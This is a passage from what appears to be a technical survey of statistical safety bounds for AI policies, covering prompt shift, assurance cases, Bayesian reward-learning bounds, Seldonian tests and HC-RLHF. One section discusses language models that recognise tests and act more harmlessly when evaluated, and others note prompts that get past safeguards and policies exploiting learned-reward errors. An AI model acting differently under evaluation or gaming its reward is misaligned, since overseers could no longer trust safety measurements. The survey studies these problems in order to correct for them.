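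Adversarial users can greatly change the distribution of prompts. Suppose one prompt in ten million gets round a chatbot's safeguards. A test of 4,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it, but it barely affects the average loss over the original distribution. If someone then posts the prompt online and it grows to 5% of traffic, the average loss can rise by 0.05. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (Shimi, 2022) describes the general problem that averaging over what a system might do now predicts its future poorly once strong optimisation makes improbable situations common. People searching for a way past a filter are one source of such optimisation, and a capable AI system pursuing a goal may be another. Attackers also adapt to the responses they get, so no fixed distribution describes their prompts. A guarantee should either explicitly exclude attackers or cover a stated type and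 number of attacks.

A developer can train a classifier to tell test prompts from users' prompts. If it is right 60% of the time on new examples, half from each source, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least about 0.2. If it does no better than chance, that is weaker evidence that the distributions are similar, since a better classifier might tell them apart.

### Models that recognise a test

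Even identical prompts don't ensure stationarity if the policy behaves differently when it recognises a test. The network's outputs only need to depend on a cue that is more common in tests, such as an artificial scenario, and this doesn't require an intention to deceive. Evaluators have found that recent language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and some models mention being tested in their written reasoning. Because a model may respond to a cue without mentioning it, counting these remarks tends to underestimate how often models recognise tests, so the count can't provide the upper limit that a guarantee needs.

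Recognition breaks one particular step of the sampling bound. In the proof of Hoeffding's bound, the limit of exp(s²/8n²) on each response's factor requires μ − cᵢ to average zero, where cᵢ is the cost of test response i. In other words, the expected cost in the test must equal the expected cost in deployment, μ. The responses can still be independent and the costs can still lie between 0 and 1, but if the expected test cost is μ_test, the product of the factors gains an extra term:

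$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(\mu-\bar c)}\big]\;\le\;e^{s(\mu-\mu_{\text{test}})}\;e^{s^2/8n}$$

The final bound then holds for μ_test instead of μ. Suppose a chatbot's average cost is 0.10 in ordinary use, but it recognises 80% of test prompts as tests, whatever their cost would have been, and responds to them harmlessly, so its expected test cost is 0.02. With 4,000 responses, Hoeffding's bound would typically be about 0.039, and further testing would bring it closer to 0.02.

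If recognising a test changes the policy's behaviour on at most a fraction ρ of test prompts, the developer can account for this by adding ρ to the upper bound, because costs lie between 0 and 1 and the change can lower the measured cost of each affected prompt by at most 1. At ρ = 10%, the bound of 0.039 becomes 0.139. Replaying real users' prompts in their original format removes some cues, and comparing costs with and without a suspected cue shows whether it matters. Neither check rules out cues that nobody has thought of.

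### Independent samples

Independence means that, once the distribution is known, knowing one response's cost doesn't help predict another's. Responses from the same conversation usually break this assumption, as do judgements from the same annotator. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions, which it describes as often violated. Makur and Singh's test also assumes independent comparisons, and they leave dependent data for future work.

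When the groups are known, the developer can average the cost within each group and apply the bound to those averages. If the 4,000 responses come from 800 conversations of five responses each, this widens Hoeffding's margin from 0.019 to 0.043. If the concern is that 40 annotators each have their own standards, there are only 40 independent averages, so the margin is 0.19, and more judgements from the same annotators wouldn't reduce it.

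Comparing variances shows whether costs within a group are correlated. If individual costs have a standard deviation of 0.10, averages of five independent costs should have a standard deviation of about 0.045. If averages over five responses from the same conversation had a standard deviation of 0.08 instead, that would imply a correlation of about 0.55 between those responses. This check finds only the groupings the developer thinks to examine, so it may miss prompts written from the same template, for example, if they look unrelated in the records.

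### Known dynamics and action probabilities

A guarantee computed in a simulator assumes that the simulator gives correct probabilities for what happens next. Small errors accumulate over time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator's probabilities are wrong by at most d in total variation at each step, a policy's real return can differ from its simulated return by up to

$$\frac{\gamma\,d}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

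With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.001, the difference can reach 9.9 on a scale where the largest possible return is 100.

Errors in the dynamics can damage reward inference even more. Skalse and Abate prove that for all the standard human models, any error in the assumed dynamics, however small, can lead to an inferred reward at a STARC distance of about 0.5 from the truth. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of +100 for one and −100 for the other average zero, so they don't affect behaviour and demonstrations can't rule them out. If the real probabilities are 51% and 49%, the average becomes 2, and larger opposing rewards would make it arbitrarily large. An error in the discount factor has a similar effect, because potential shaping terms cancel only for the γ that defines them, and researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. Restricting the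 class of reward functions to exclude such cancelling terms may avoid the problem, but the class must still contain R*.

A developer can check the dynamics by comparing the simulator's predictions with real runs that were not used to build it. The demonstrator's beliefs also matter, because an owner who wrongly thinks a dish is heatproof may put it in the oven without wanting it to crack.

The usual method for estimating a new policy's return from records of an old one requires the old policy's action probabilities. It weights each recorded run by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it than the old one, which means dividing by the old policy's probability at every step. If the recorded probability is 0.50 but the true one was 0.45, that step's weight is 10% too low, and over 20 such steps the run's weight falls to 12% of its correct value. The weights should average 1 when the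 old policy could take every action that the new one takes, so an average far from 1 is a warning. Software that changes a language model's sampling settings can make the recorded probabilities wrong, and recording the ones used for sampling prevents this. A developer who tests the new policy directly doesn't need the old policy's probabilities.

### Adding doubt about the assumptions to δ

Let A stand for all the assumptions together, and call the outcome bad if the procedure gives a false bound. Then

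$$\Pr(\text{bad})=\Pr(\text{bad}\mid A)\Pr(A)+\Pr(\text{bad}\mid \text{not }A)\Pr(\text{not }A)\;\le\;\delta+\Pr(A\text{ false})$$

The probabilities here are degrees of belief, since A is either true or false and no sampling process generates it. For a confidence bound, the calculation applies before anyone sees the data, because the results may change what a reader should believe about this policy.

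With δ = 0.05 and 10% doubt about A, the ceiling is 0.15. Cutting δ to 0.001 requires 2.3 times as much data for the same Hoeffding margin and lowers the ceiling only to about 0.10. Halving the doubt while keeping δ at 0.05 also gives 0.10. If A consists of six assumptions and a reader has 3% doubt about each, the total doubt could be as high as 18%, which would raise the ceiling to 0.23.

The ceiling is pessimistic, because a bound can remain true when an assumption is false. If the bound would fail in only 30% of the cases where A is false, then 10% doubt and δ = 0.05 give a probability of 0.075. But the 30% also needs evidence. Weakening the assumption and widening the bound is more dependable. A reader might have 20% doubt that users' prompts match the test prompts exactly, but only 5% doubt that the total variation distance between the two distributions is below 0.02. Using the second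 assumption instead adds 0.02 to the bound and removes 15 percentage points of doubt.

A developer can base these doubts on how often similar assumptions have failed, since no formula provides them. The developer can record the reasons in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. Readers who disagree with one figure can then replace it and recalculate.

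The table below does this for a chatbot, with invented figures. The developer has scored 4,000 responses with a learned cost model and obtained an upper bound of 0.039 on the average score at δ = 0.05. Adding 0.01 for the cost model's error and 0.02 for changes in prompts and behaviour gives a bound of 0.069 on average harm. The doubts about the assumptions add up to 0.16. Adding δ to this, the probability that the procedure gives a false bound is at most 0.21.

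| Assumption | What happens if it is false | Check | Remaining doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators' choices reflect harm, as the Bradley–Terry model describes | The costs measure something else, such as rudeness | Compare inferred costs with cases that specialists have settled | 4% |
| One cost function can represent the pooled judgements of the stated groups | The average hides disagreement or cycles | Test transitivity on repeated comparisons and fit each group separately | 3% |
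| The cost model's average error on this version's responses is at most 0.01 | Training may have exploited the cost model's errors | Have people rate responses from this version | 2% |
| Changes in prompts and recognition of tests together raise average harm by at most 0.02, excluding organised attacks | The bound describes only the test | Compare new prompts with test prompts, replay real traffic and retest monthly | 6% |
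| The 4,000 responses are independent | The margin is too narrow | Use one response per user and compare variances across templates and days | 1% |
| Dynamics and old action probabilities are correct | No effect, because the test uses single responses from the new policy | None needed | 0% |

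## Bounding a policy's return from demonstrations and preferences

The chatbot's developer could average the scores for every test response. Someone who teaches a robot by demonstration has no scores, because a demonstration shows what the teacher did but not how much reward it earned. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, point out that evaluating a policy from demonstrations is harder than evaluating it from an old policy's records, since those records include rewards and the evaluator usually knows the old policy's action probabilities. An evaluator who has only demonstrations must derive a bound from what they imply about R*.

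### Matching the expert's feature counts

The earliest bounds avoid having to identify R*. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that R*(s) = w*·φ(s), where each of the k features in φ lies between 0 and 1 and the absolute weights sum to at most 1. The return of a policy is then

$$V_{R^*}^{\pi}=w^*\cdot\mu(\pi),\qquad \mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big]$$

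The vector μ(π) contains the policy's feature counts, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. For a driver, these might be the time spent in each lane and the number of collisions. If a learner's feature counts are within a distance ε of the expert's, its return is within ε of the expert's under every reward function in the class, so the bound doesn't require knowing which one is correct.

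To find such a policy, the algorithm looks for the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and repeats. Once that margin is at most ε, some random mixture of the policies found nearly matches the expert's counts.

The failure probability δ enters because the expert's counts are estimated from m demonstrations. Each count lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so Hoeffding's inequality limits the error in each one, and a union bound covers all k. With probability at least 1−δ, the learner's return is at most ε below the expert's if

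$$m\;\ge\;\frac{2k}{\big(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\big)^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Syed and Schapire (2008), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the reward weights that make the learner perform worst relative to the expert. If the designer knows which features are good and which are bad, the learner can outperform the expert, whereas a learner that matches the expert's feature counts also copies the expert's faults. Ignoring approximation errors, their data requirement replaces the factor k outside the logarithm with 9, where k is the number of features, so it is lower only when k is greater than 9.

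Both requirements are large even for small problems. With eight features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible loss), they are about 9,200 and 10,400 demonstrations.

Much of the bound's looseness comes from covering every reward function in the class, including those the demonstrations make very unlikely. Feature counts record only where the expert went. A driver who swerves around a car has shown that collisions are bad, but the counts show only a lane change and no collision. The guarantee is also relative to the expert, so if the expert's policy loss is 3, a learner that matches the expert has a loss of about 3 too.

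Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) gives an algorithm that matches any expert to within ε with on the order of 1/ε² samples, if the value of each action under any policy is linear in known features. Without linearity, it needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples, so halving ε takes 16 times as much data. Like the convergence rates discussed earlier, these rates give no bound for a particular robot.

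### From sampled rewards to a bound

Brown and Niekum use the information in the expert's choices that feature counts discard. Their starting point is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a method by Ramachandran and Amir that produces a posterior distribution over reward functions. Its likelihood assumes that the demonstrator chooses action a in state s with probability

$$\Pr(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\,c\,Q_R^*(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\,c\,Q_R^*(s,b)}}$$

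Here Q*_R(s,a) is the return from taking action a and then acting optimally under R, and c measures how reliably the demonstrator picks better actions. At c = 0, the demonstrator acts at random. At c = 10, the demonstrator is 37% as likely to pick an action whose return is 0.1 below the best as to pick the best action, and at c = 50 this falls to 0.7%.

Given any policy π to evaluate, the algorithm has four steps.

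1. Draw N reward functions R₁, …, R_N from the posterior. A Markov chain does this by proposing a small change to the weights, recomputing the optimal values, and accepting or rejecting the change according to how well the new weights explain the demonstrations. The absolute weights always sum to 1, which fixes the scale.
2. Compute the policy loss under each one, Zᵢ = V*_{Rᵢ} − V^π_{Rᵢ}.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest, Y₁ ≤ … ≤ Y_N.
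4. Report Y_k, where z is the 1−δ quantile of the standard normal distribution and

$$k=\Big\lceil N\alpha+z\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}-\tfrac12\Big\rceil$$

The result is an upper bound on the value at risk (VaR) of the loss at level α. Suppose N = 1,000, α = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, so z = 1.645. Then Nα = 950 and √(Nα(1 − α)) ≈ 6.89. Multiplying the square root by z gives 11.34, and 950 + 11.34 − 0.5 = 960.84. This rounds up to k = 961, so the bound is the 961st smallest loss.

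The 950th loss has only about an even chance of reaching the true 95% quantile, because the number of sampled losses below that quantile varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.89. The 961st has roughly a 95% chance. (The exact binomial figure is 94%, so a strict user would take the 962nd.) These figures assume independent samples, but successive states of a Markov chain resemble each other, so Brown and Niekum keep only every 20th.

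In this algorithm, δ covers only the error in locating the quantile from a finite number of samples. Drawing more samples makes that error negligible. With a million samples, k is 950,358, barely above 95% of them. The parameter α accounts for uncertainty about R* itself. Even with unlimited samples, 5% of the posterior probability can belong to reward functions under which the loss exceeds the bound. So α has the role that 1−δ has in the template for a guarantee. Because the bound is a credible bound, it depends on the prior and on c.

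### Tests on grids and a simulated road

To test the bound, Brown and Niekum generated 200 random navigation tasks on 9×9 grids. Each cell had one of eight terrain features, and random weights determined the true reward. A move went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy for 100 steps from one of nine starting cells, and c was 100. To compare the bound with the older ones, they evaluated a policy from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

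| Bound on policy loss (averages) | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Share of trials where it held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VaR, α = 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| VaR, α = 0.99 | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

No loss in these grids can exceed 10, so the older bound is vacuous in all three columns. (The formula printed in the paper gives about 102 for one demonstration instead of 142.59, but 102 is also vacuous.) The older bound would need about 200 demonstrations to fall below 10 and 23,146 to match the 0.94 that the new method reached with one.

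The 98% is unsurprising because the true weights came from the same uniform distribution that the algorithm used as its prior, and the demonstrators were optimal, which is nearly what c = 100 assumes. Under those conditions, a 95% credible bound should hold about 95% of the time. The result is good evidence that the computation works, but little evidence of how often the bound would hold for a person whose preferences and mistakes don't follow the model.

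In a second test, Brown and Niekum checked whether the bound could rank three driving policies given a single demonstration. The demonstrator avoided collisions, stayed on the road and changed lanes at random. For comparison, they also computed a worst-case bound, the largest gap between the demonstration and the policy in any one feature count.

| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | VaR bound, α = 0.95 |
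| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers the right lane and avoids cars | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road and ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road and tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound ranks the safe driver last because that driver prefers the right lane, so its lane counts differ greatly from the demonstrator's. Collisions are too infrequent to produce as large a gap. The VaR bound ranks the drivers correctly because reward functions that favour collisions don't explain why the demonstrator kept steering around cars.

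The same method can also improve a policy. In a small example, the only demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones, but not by how much. The most probable reward function made red only slightly worse, so the best policy for that function crossed red cells when started from a new point. Brown and Niekum then changed the policy one action at a time, keeping whichever change most reduced the 99% VaR, and ended with a policy that avoided red.

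The bound failed when the demonstrator was less careful than the algorithm assumed. In a test where the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, bounds computed with c between 1 and 10 were highly accurate and still tighter than the feature-count bound, but those computed with c = 50 often fell below the true loss.

At c = 50, an action that gives up 0.2 of return is about 1/22,000 as likely as the best action. A run of random actions therefore has almost no probability under the true reward function, and the sampler moves to false reward functions under which those actions were sensible. More demonstrations from the same person would add more such actions. Earlier researchers had used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrators, so 50 was an ordinary choice. Brown and Niekum leave the tuning of c to future work. Until somebody has measured a demonstrator's error rate, it seems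 wise to report the bound for several values of c.

### Making the method fast enough for Atari

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has to find the best policy for every reward function it considers. This is quick on a small grid, but for an Atari game it takes more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor. At that rate, sampling 100,000 reward functions would take over a century. Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX), the method of Brown and colleagues, samples that many in about five minutes on a laptop.

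The largest saving comes from replacing the likelihood. The teacher ranks several demonstrations from worst to best, and the algorithm applies the Bradley–Terry model to each pair. If Φᵢ is the sum of the features over demonstration i, the likelihood of the rankings is

$$\Pr(\text{rankings}\mid w)=\prod_{j\,\succ\, i}\frac{e^{\,w\cdot\Phi_j}}{e^{\,w\cdot\Phi_i}+e^{\,w\cdot\Phi_j}}$$

This requires only each demonstration's return under w, so there is no need to find the best policy.

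The features come from a neural network that reduces the last four screen images to 64 numbers. Brown and colleagues train it on the demonstrations with several tasks, such as predicting which action the player took between two moments, how far apart two moments are, and which of two demonstrations ranks higher. They then freeze everything except the final layer of weights, w, which they keep at length 1. The network therefore processes each demonstration only once, and testing a new w on 12 demonstrations then takes 12 dot products.

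Evaluating a policy takes just as little compute. Brown and colleagues run the policy 100 times to estimate its feature counts Φ_π. If W is a matrix with one sampled w in each row, the product WΦ_π contains the policy's return under every sampled reward function. The 5% quantile of these returns is the 95% lower bound.

To stay fast, the method bounds return instead of policy loss. Computing the loss would mean finding the best policy for each sampled reward, which would require the long training runs again. The method also treats the average over 100 runs as exact, although 100 runs can easily miss a rare disaster.

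Bayesian REX also needs variety in the demonstrations it ranks. On 6×6 grids, Brown and colleagues compared the two methods by the average loss of the policies they learned. With ten ranked random runs, Bayesian REX had a loss of 0.019, about the same as the older method's 0.020 with ten optimal demonstrations. With only two ranked runs, which provide a single comparison, its loss was 1.78. When all the demonstrations were optimal and the algorithm automatically ranked them above random runs, its loss was still 0.034 with 30 demonstrations, compared with 0.006 for the older method.

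### What the Atari bounds got right and wrong

In the Atari experiments, the algorithm received 12 mediocre demonstrations of each game and had no access to the score. Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by their true scores, so the preferences contained no human error. They computed bounds for four policies saved at different stages of training on the true score, and for a policy that did nothing. In Breakout, they also tested a policy trained on the most probable learned reward.

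| Game and policy | True score | Predicted mean return | 95% lower bound | Lower bound after more rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider, last of the four | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 | – |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557 | – |
| Breakout, last of the four | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Breakout, trained on the learned reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370 | 289 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 |
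| Seaquest, last of the four | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 | 1.5 |
| Seaquest, does nothing | 0 | 2,472 | 843 | −578 |

In Beam Rider, the success described in the first section, the bound exposed a do-nothing policy that had the highest predicted mean. The policy's predicted reward was only about 0.001 per step, against 0.019 for the best player, but its mean was higher because its runs lasted about 100,000 steps, compared with 3,000. The demonstrations contained little evidence of what an idle step was worth, so at the 5% quantile the policy's predicted reward was −0.016 per step, which added up to −1,557 over such a long run.

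In Breakout, the lower bound was misleading in both directions. The policy trained on the learned reward scored 401, nearly ten times as much as the best of the four, but had by far the lowest bound. The best demonstration had scored only 32 and never reached the upper rows of bricks, so the data couldn't rule out that hitting those rows was bad. A very low bound is reasonable given that uncertainty, but it would have led a cautious user to reject the best player. The do-nothing policy, which never released the ball, had a bound of 1.0, higher than the 0.5 of the weakest trained policy, which did score points.

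Brown and colleagues then added one run of each of these two policies to the rankings, one as better than all 12 demonstrations and the other as worse. With these additions, the bounds ranked all six policies correctly, so a few well-chosen comparisons can greatly reduce the uncertainty. However, the added runs came from the same two policies that had been misranked, so the result doesn't show that the bounds would correctly rank a policy with a different exploit.

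The paper's appendix reports a plainer failure in Seaquest, where the do-nothing policy had a lower bound of 843, more than 30 times that of any policy that actually played. Nearly all the sampled reward functions rewarded survival, so the lower quantile was as wrong as the mean. Adding one ranked segment of idle play corrected this too, but that required someone to suspect the problem first.

Two further tests show when such failures can occur. In Space Invaders, a run in which a person hid behind a barrier and scored 0 had a bound of 39.0, while a run in which a person shot only some of the aliens and scored 315 had a bound of 25.9. The first run was longer, and the order was correct when Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps. In Beam Rider, they compared 2,000-step segments from a policy trained on the learned reward and a policy trained on the true score. The policy trained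 on the learned reward had the higher bound, 38.1 against 19.5, but the lower score, 649 against 2,135. Training on a learned reward finds behaviour that the reward overrates, and a bound computed from the same posterior can contain the same error.

Ways of representing uncertainty that need less computation did worse in several games. Brown and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to produce varied predictions. In Seaquest, dropout gave the do-nothing policy a lower bound of 10,479, compared with 214 for the best of the four trained policies. In Beam Rider, an ensemble of five separately trained networks gave the best of the four policies a smaller lower bound than the worst.

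None of these experiments tests how often the bounds hold. The weights have length 1, so a bound of 31.5 is in normalised reward units, which cannot be converted into on-screen points. One can therefore check whether the bounds rank policies correctly, but not whether the true return lies above 31.5. The only evidence that the bounds hold as often as they should comes from the small grids, where the true reward was in the assumed class. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the Markov chain explores the posterior quickly and the preferences are accurate.

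### Deciding when a robot has seen enough

A robot can also use a bound of this kind to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations. In the method of Trinh and colleagues, the robot updates its posterior after each demonstration, finds the best policy for the most probable reward, and computes a 95% confidence bound on the VaR of that policy's normalised loss. If the bound is at most the user's tolerance τ, the robot declares that it has enough demonstrations.

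On 5×5 grids with four features, the bounds came close to zero within five or six demonstrations. For τ = 10%, Trinh and colleagues calculate that Abbeel and Ng's bound would require about 1.6 million demonstrations and Syed and Schapire's about 3.7 million.

They compared their rule with two simpler ones. The first stops when several demonstrations in a row leave the policy unchanged. It was often wrong, since a policy may stay the same just because the recent demonstrations were alike. The second sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the policy reproduces all of them. This was accurate, but on the grid and driving tasks the VaR rule needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations. Letting the robot request a demonstration in the state with the highest bound on its loss reduced the number needed by a further 13%.

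With this rule, the robot stopped too early less than 5% of the time in simulations, as long as fewer than about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. Eleven people then taught simulated robots with τ = 30%. About 14% of their demonstrations were suboptimal on the grid and 8% in the driving task. The robots stopped after seeing demonstrations in about a quarter of the states, while the simpler rules needed demonstrations in 45% to 69% of them. Participants rated the resulting policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

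Checking the bound after every demonstration can amount to testing until the result looks good. If R* is drawn from the prior and the likelihood is correct, the posterior probability is still correct when the robot stops. But for a particular teacher with a fixed R*, the chance of stopping too early may exceed 5%.

For users who already have a robot, Trinh and colleagues also offer a version that stops when the new policy improves on the old policy's return by a large enough percentage. But adding a constant to every reward changes this percentage, and if the old policy's return is close to zero, even a trivial improvement produces a very large percentage. Dividing the improvement by the gap between the best policy's return and the old one's would avoid both problems.

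### Reward posteriors for language models

Both approaches have counterparts for language models. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* adapts a method similar to Syed and Schapire's to a system that learns from one correct answer to each training question, as in supervised fine-tuning. It assumes only that the rule determining which answers are correct belongs to a limited class. The system can then learn to answer nearly as well as the demonstrator from a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of the number of rules in the class, so squaring the number of rules only doubles the number of examples. Like Hanneke and colleagues' theorem, this one doesn't evaluate any particular trained model.

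Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, compute a posterior over rewards for language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They first train a model by reinforcement learning to be less toxic, using a toxicity classifier's score as R*, so that R* is known. For each prompt, they pair a short completion from the trained model with one from the original model and treat the trained model's completion as preferred. As in Bayesian REX, the reward is a weighted sum of frozen network features and the likelihood is Bradley–Terry. To avoid running a Markov chain, they approximate the posterior by a normal distribution with independent weights.

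They added the data in five rounds, and the posterior narrowed each time. To test whether the inferred reward was usable, they trained the original model on the posterior mean. With the mean from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing repetitive, broken-off text. With the means from later rounds, its answers stayed fluent and toxicity fell about as much as under the true classifier. On a separate data set about helpfulness, the inferred reward for the largest model ranked 73% of pairs correctly.

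Bou and colleagues don't compute a bound on any policy's return, although they have nearly everything they need to do so. One could draw many sets of weights from the posterior, multiply each by the average features of a model's responses, and take the 5% quantile of the results, as Bayesian REX does for Atari. This bound would probably be too optimistic, because features in a language model often overlap, and the data may then determine the sum of two weights but not each weight separately. If the two weights have a correlation of −0.99 in the true posterior, an approximation that treats them as independent gives each about one-seventh of its true standard deviation.

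A narrowing posterior doesn't show that the bound would hold either, since a posterior narrows with more data even when its likelihood is wrong. Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the reward's variance and a response's distance from the training data. They take this as confirmation that the method recognises unfamiliar inputs, but much of the correlation follows from the formula, because the variance of a weighted sum grows with the size of the features regardless of the data.

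In the 2025 talk *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty*, Brown lists performance bounds for rewards learned from any type of human feedback as a research goal. The toxicity experiment would be convenient for testing such a bound, because anyone can run the classifier that serves as R*. Researchers could train many models, use the posterior to bound each one's improvement over the original as a fraction of a reference model's improvement, and count how often the bounds hold under the classifier's scores. Using a fraction would remove the unknown scale and zero point that prevented this check in Atari.

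## Returning a policy only if it passes a statistical test

The bounds in the previous section evaluate a policy that has already been trained. A training algorithm can also compute a bound on the policy it produces and withhold that policy if the bound isn't good enough. The guarantee then covers the whole procedure, which returns an unacceptable policy with probability at most δ.

### Training on one part of the data and testing on the rest

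Philip Thomas and five co-authors named such procedures Seldonian algorithms in 2019. In the usual design, which Chittepu and colleagues follow, the algorithm splits the data into two parts and uses the first to train one candidate policy, π_c. It then uses the second part to compute an upper bound U on the candidate's average cost, μ(π_c). The algorithm returns the candidate if U is at most the tolerance τ, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

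The proof is short. The algorithm returns an unacceptable policy only if the candidate's true cost is above τ while U is at or below τ. In that case U is below the cost it should bound from above, so the bound is false:

$$\Pr\big(U\le\tau<\mu(\pi_c)\big)\;\le\;\Pr\big(U<\mu(\pi_c)\big)\;\le\;\delta$$

The inequality holds however the algorithm found the candidate, even if training was badly tuned or optimised the wrong objective. But the second part of the data must play no role in choosing the candidate. If it did, the bound would need the correction for multiple candidates described earlier.

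A Seldonian algorithm's guarantee counts "No Solution Found" as acceptable by definition, so an algorithm that always returns it satisfies the guarantee. A report on a Seldonian algorithm should therefore also give the rate at which candidates pass. Chittepu and colleagues let the user decide what to do after "No Solution Found". The user might go back to the base model, but that model hasn't passed the test either, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

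### Testing a policy on another policy's records

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) used this design four years before it had a name, with a lower bound on return instead of an upper bound on cost. The user chooses the lowest acceptable return and δ. One test application was digital marketing, with real data from a large company. Such a company has records of the adverts its current policy showed, and would rather not try an untested policy on its customers. In his dissertation that year, Thomas presented the underlying problem of computing a confidence bound for one policy from the records of others as new.

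The solution is importance sampling, the reweighting of old records mentioned earlier. For a recorded run h with states s_t, actions a_t and return G(h), the weighted return is

$$X=G(h)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The probability of a run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the product above equals Pr_new(h)/Pr_old(h). Averaging X over the old policy's runs then gives the new policy's return:

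$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[X]=\sum_h \Pr\nolimits_{\text{old}}(h)\,\frac{\Pr_{\text{new}}(h)}{\Pr_{\text{old}}(h)}\,G(h)=\sum_h \Pr\nolimits_{\text{new}}(h)\,G(h)$$

This requires no model of the environment, but the weights can vary enormously. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and the new policy picks the first action 90% of the time. Each first action multiplies the weight by 1.8 and each second action by 0.2. A run of 20 first actions has a weight of about 127,000, and the old policy produces about one such run in a million. The weights average 1 but have a standard deviation of about 141, so estimating even their average with a standard error of 0.1 would take about two million runs. Smaller samples usually miss the largest weights and give an estimate that is too low. An underestimate is safe for a lower bound on return but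 would be dangerous for an upper bound on cost.

Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to turn the weighted returns into a lower bound. The first caps every weighted return at some value c and applies an empirical Bernstein-type inequality. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the weighted returns are never negative and capping can only lower their average. A lower bound on the capped average is therefore also a lower bound on the return. Raising c discards less of the return but widens the margin. With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, one term of the margin is 0.09 at c = 10 and 0.86 at c = 100. The algorithm uses a twentieth of the data to choose c.

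The other two are Student's t bound and a bootstrap, which resamples the data 2,000 times and uses the spread of the resampled averages, with a correction for skew. Both give tighter bounds than the capped bound but can be wrong more often than δ. In 100,000 trials on data with a long upper tail, the capped bound was never wrong, and the bootstrap's error rate stayed near the permitted 5% at every sample size from 20 to 2,000. The t bound's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% in large ones. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "safe" if it uses the capped bound and "semi-safe" if it uses either of the others, because those need an extra assumption that is false but often reasonable.

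To find a candidate, the algorithm uses the training data and the number of runs in the test to predict the lower bound that the test would give each policy it considers. It chooses the policy with the highest estimated return among those it predicts will pass. If it predicts that none will pass, it chooses the policy with the highest predicted bound. With few training runs, this search tends to find a policy that looks excellent on those runs but fails the test. A second version therefore considers only mixtures of the initial policy and a new one, and sets the proportions by cross-validation, which checks each choice on training runs held back from the search.

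Importance sampling is impractical for long text because small differences in probability multiply across every token, and a 200-token response involves 200 choices. However, a developer can generate responses from a candidate language model without showing them to users, so the test needs fresh prompts and a way to score the responses, but not the old policy's records.

### A safety test for a language model

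High-Confidence Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (HC-RLHF), by Chittepu and colleagues, builds on Safe RLHF, by Dai and others. Safe RLHF learns a reward model r from judgements of which response is more helpful, and a cost model C from judgements of which is more harmful. It then maximises average reward while keeping average cost at or below 0. It has no test at the end, so it gives no bound on the chance that the final model breaks this limit.

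HC-RLHF adds the test and makes training stricter so that the candidate is likely to pass. Training maximises average reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned starting model, subject to

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C]+K(\delta)\,\hat{S}[C]\le\tau,\qquad K(\delta)=4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt B}+2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,n_s-1}}{\sqrt{n_s}}$$

Here Ê[C] and Ŝ[C] are the estimated mean and standard deviation of the cost, B is the number of responses in a training batch, and n_s is the number of responses in the safety test. Without the factors 4 and 2, which Chittepu and colleagues chose by experiment, each term would be the margin of a t bound for one of these sample sizes. The constraint is deliberately pessimistic because training evaluates the policy repeatedly on the same prompts, which makes the policy look safer than it is. To enforce the constraint, the algorithm subtracts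 a multiple λ of the excess cost from the reward and raises λ while the policy exceeds the limit.

With δ = 0.1, n_s = 4,000 and a batch of 32 responses per processor, K is about 0.97. Training therefore pushes the mean cost nearly one standard deviation below τ, although the test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations.

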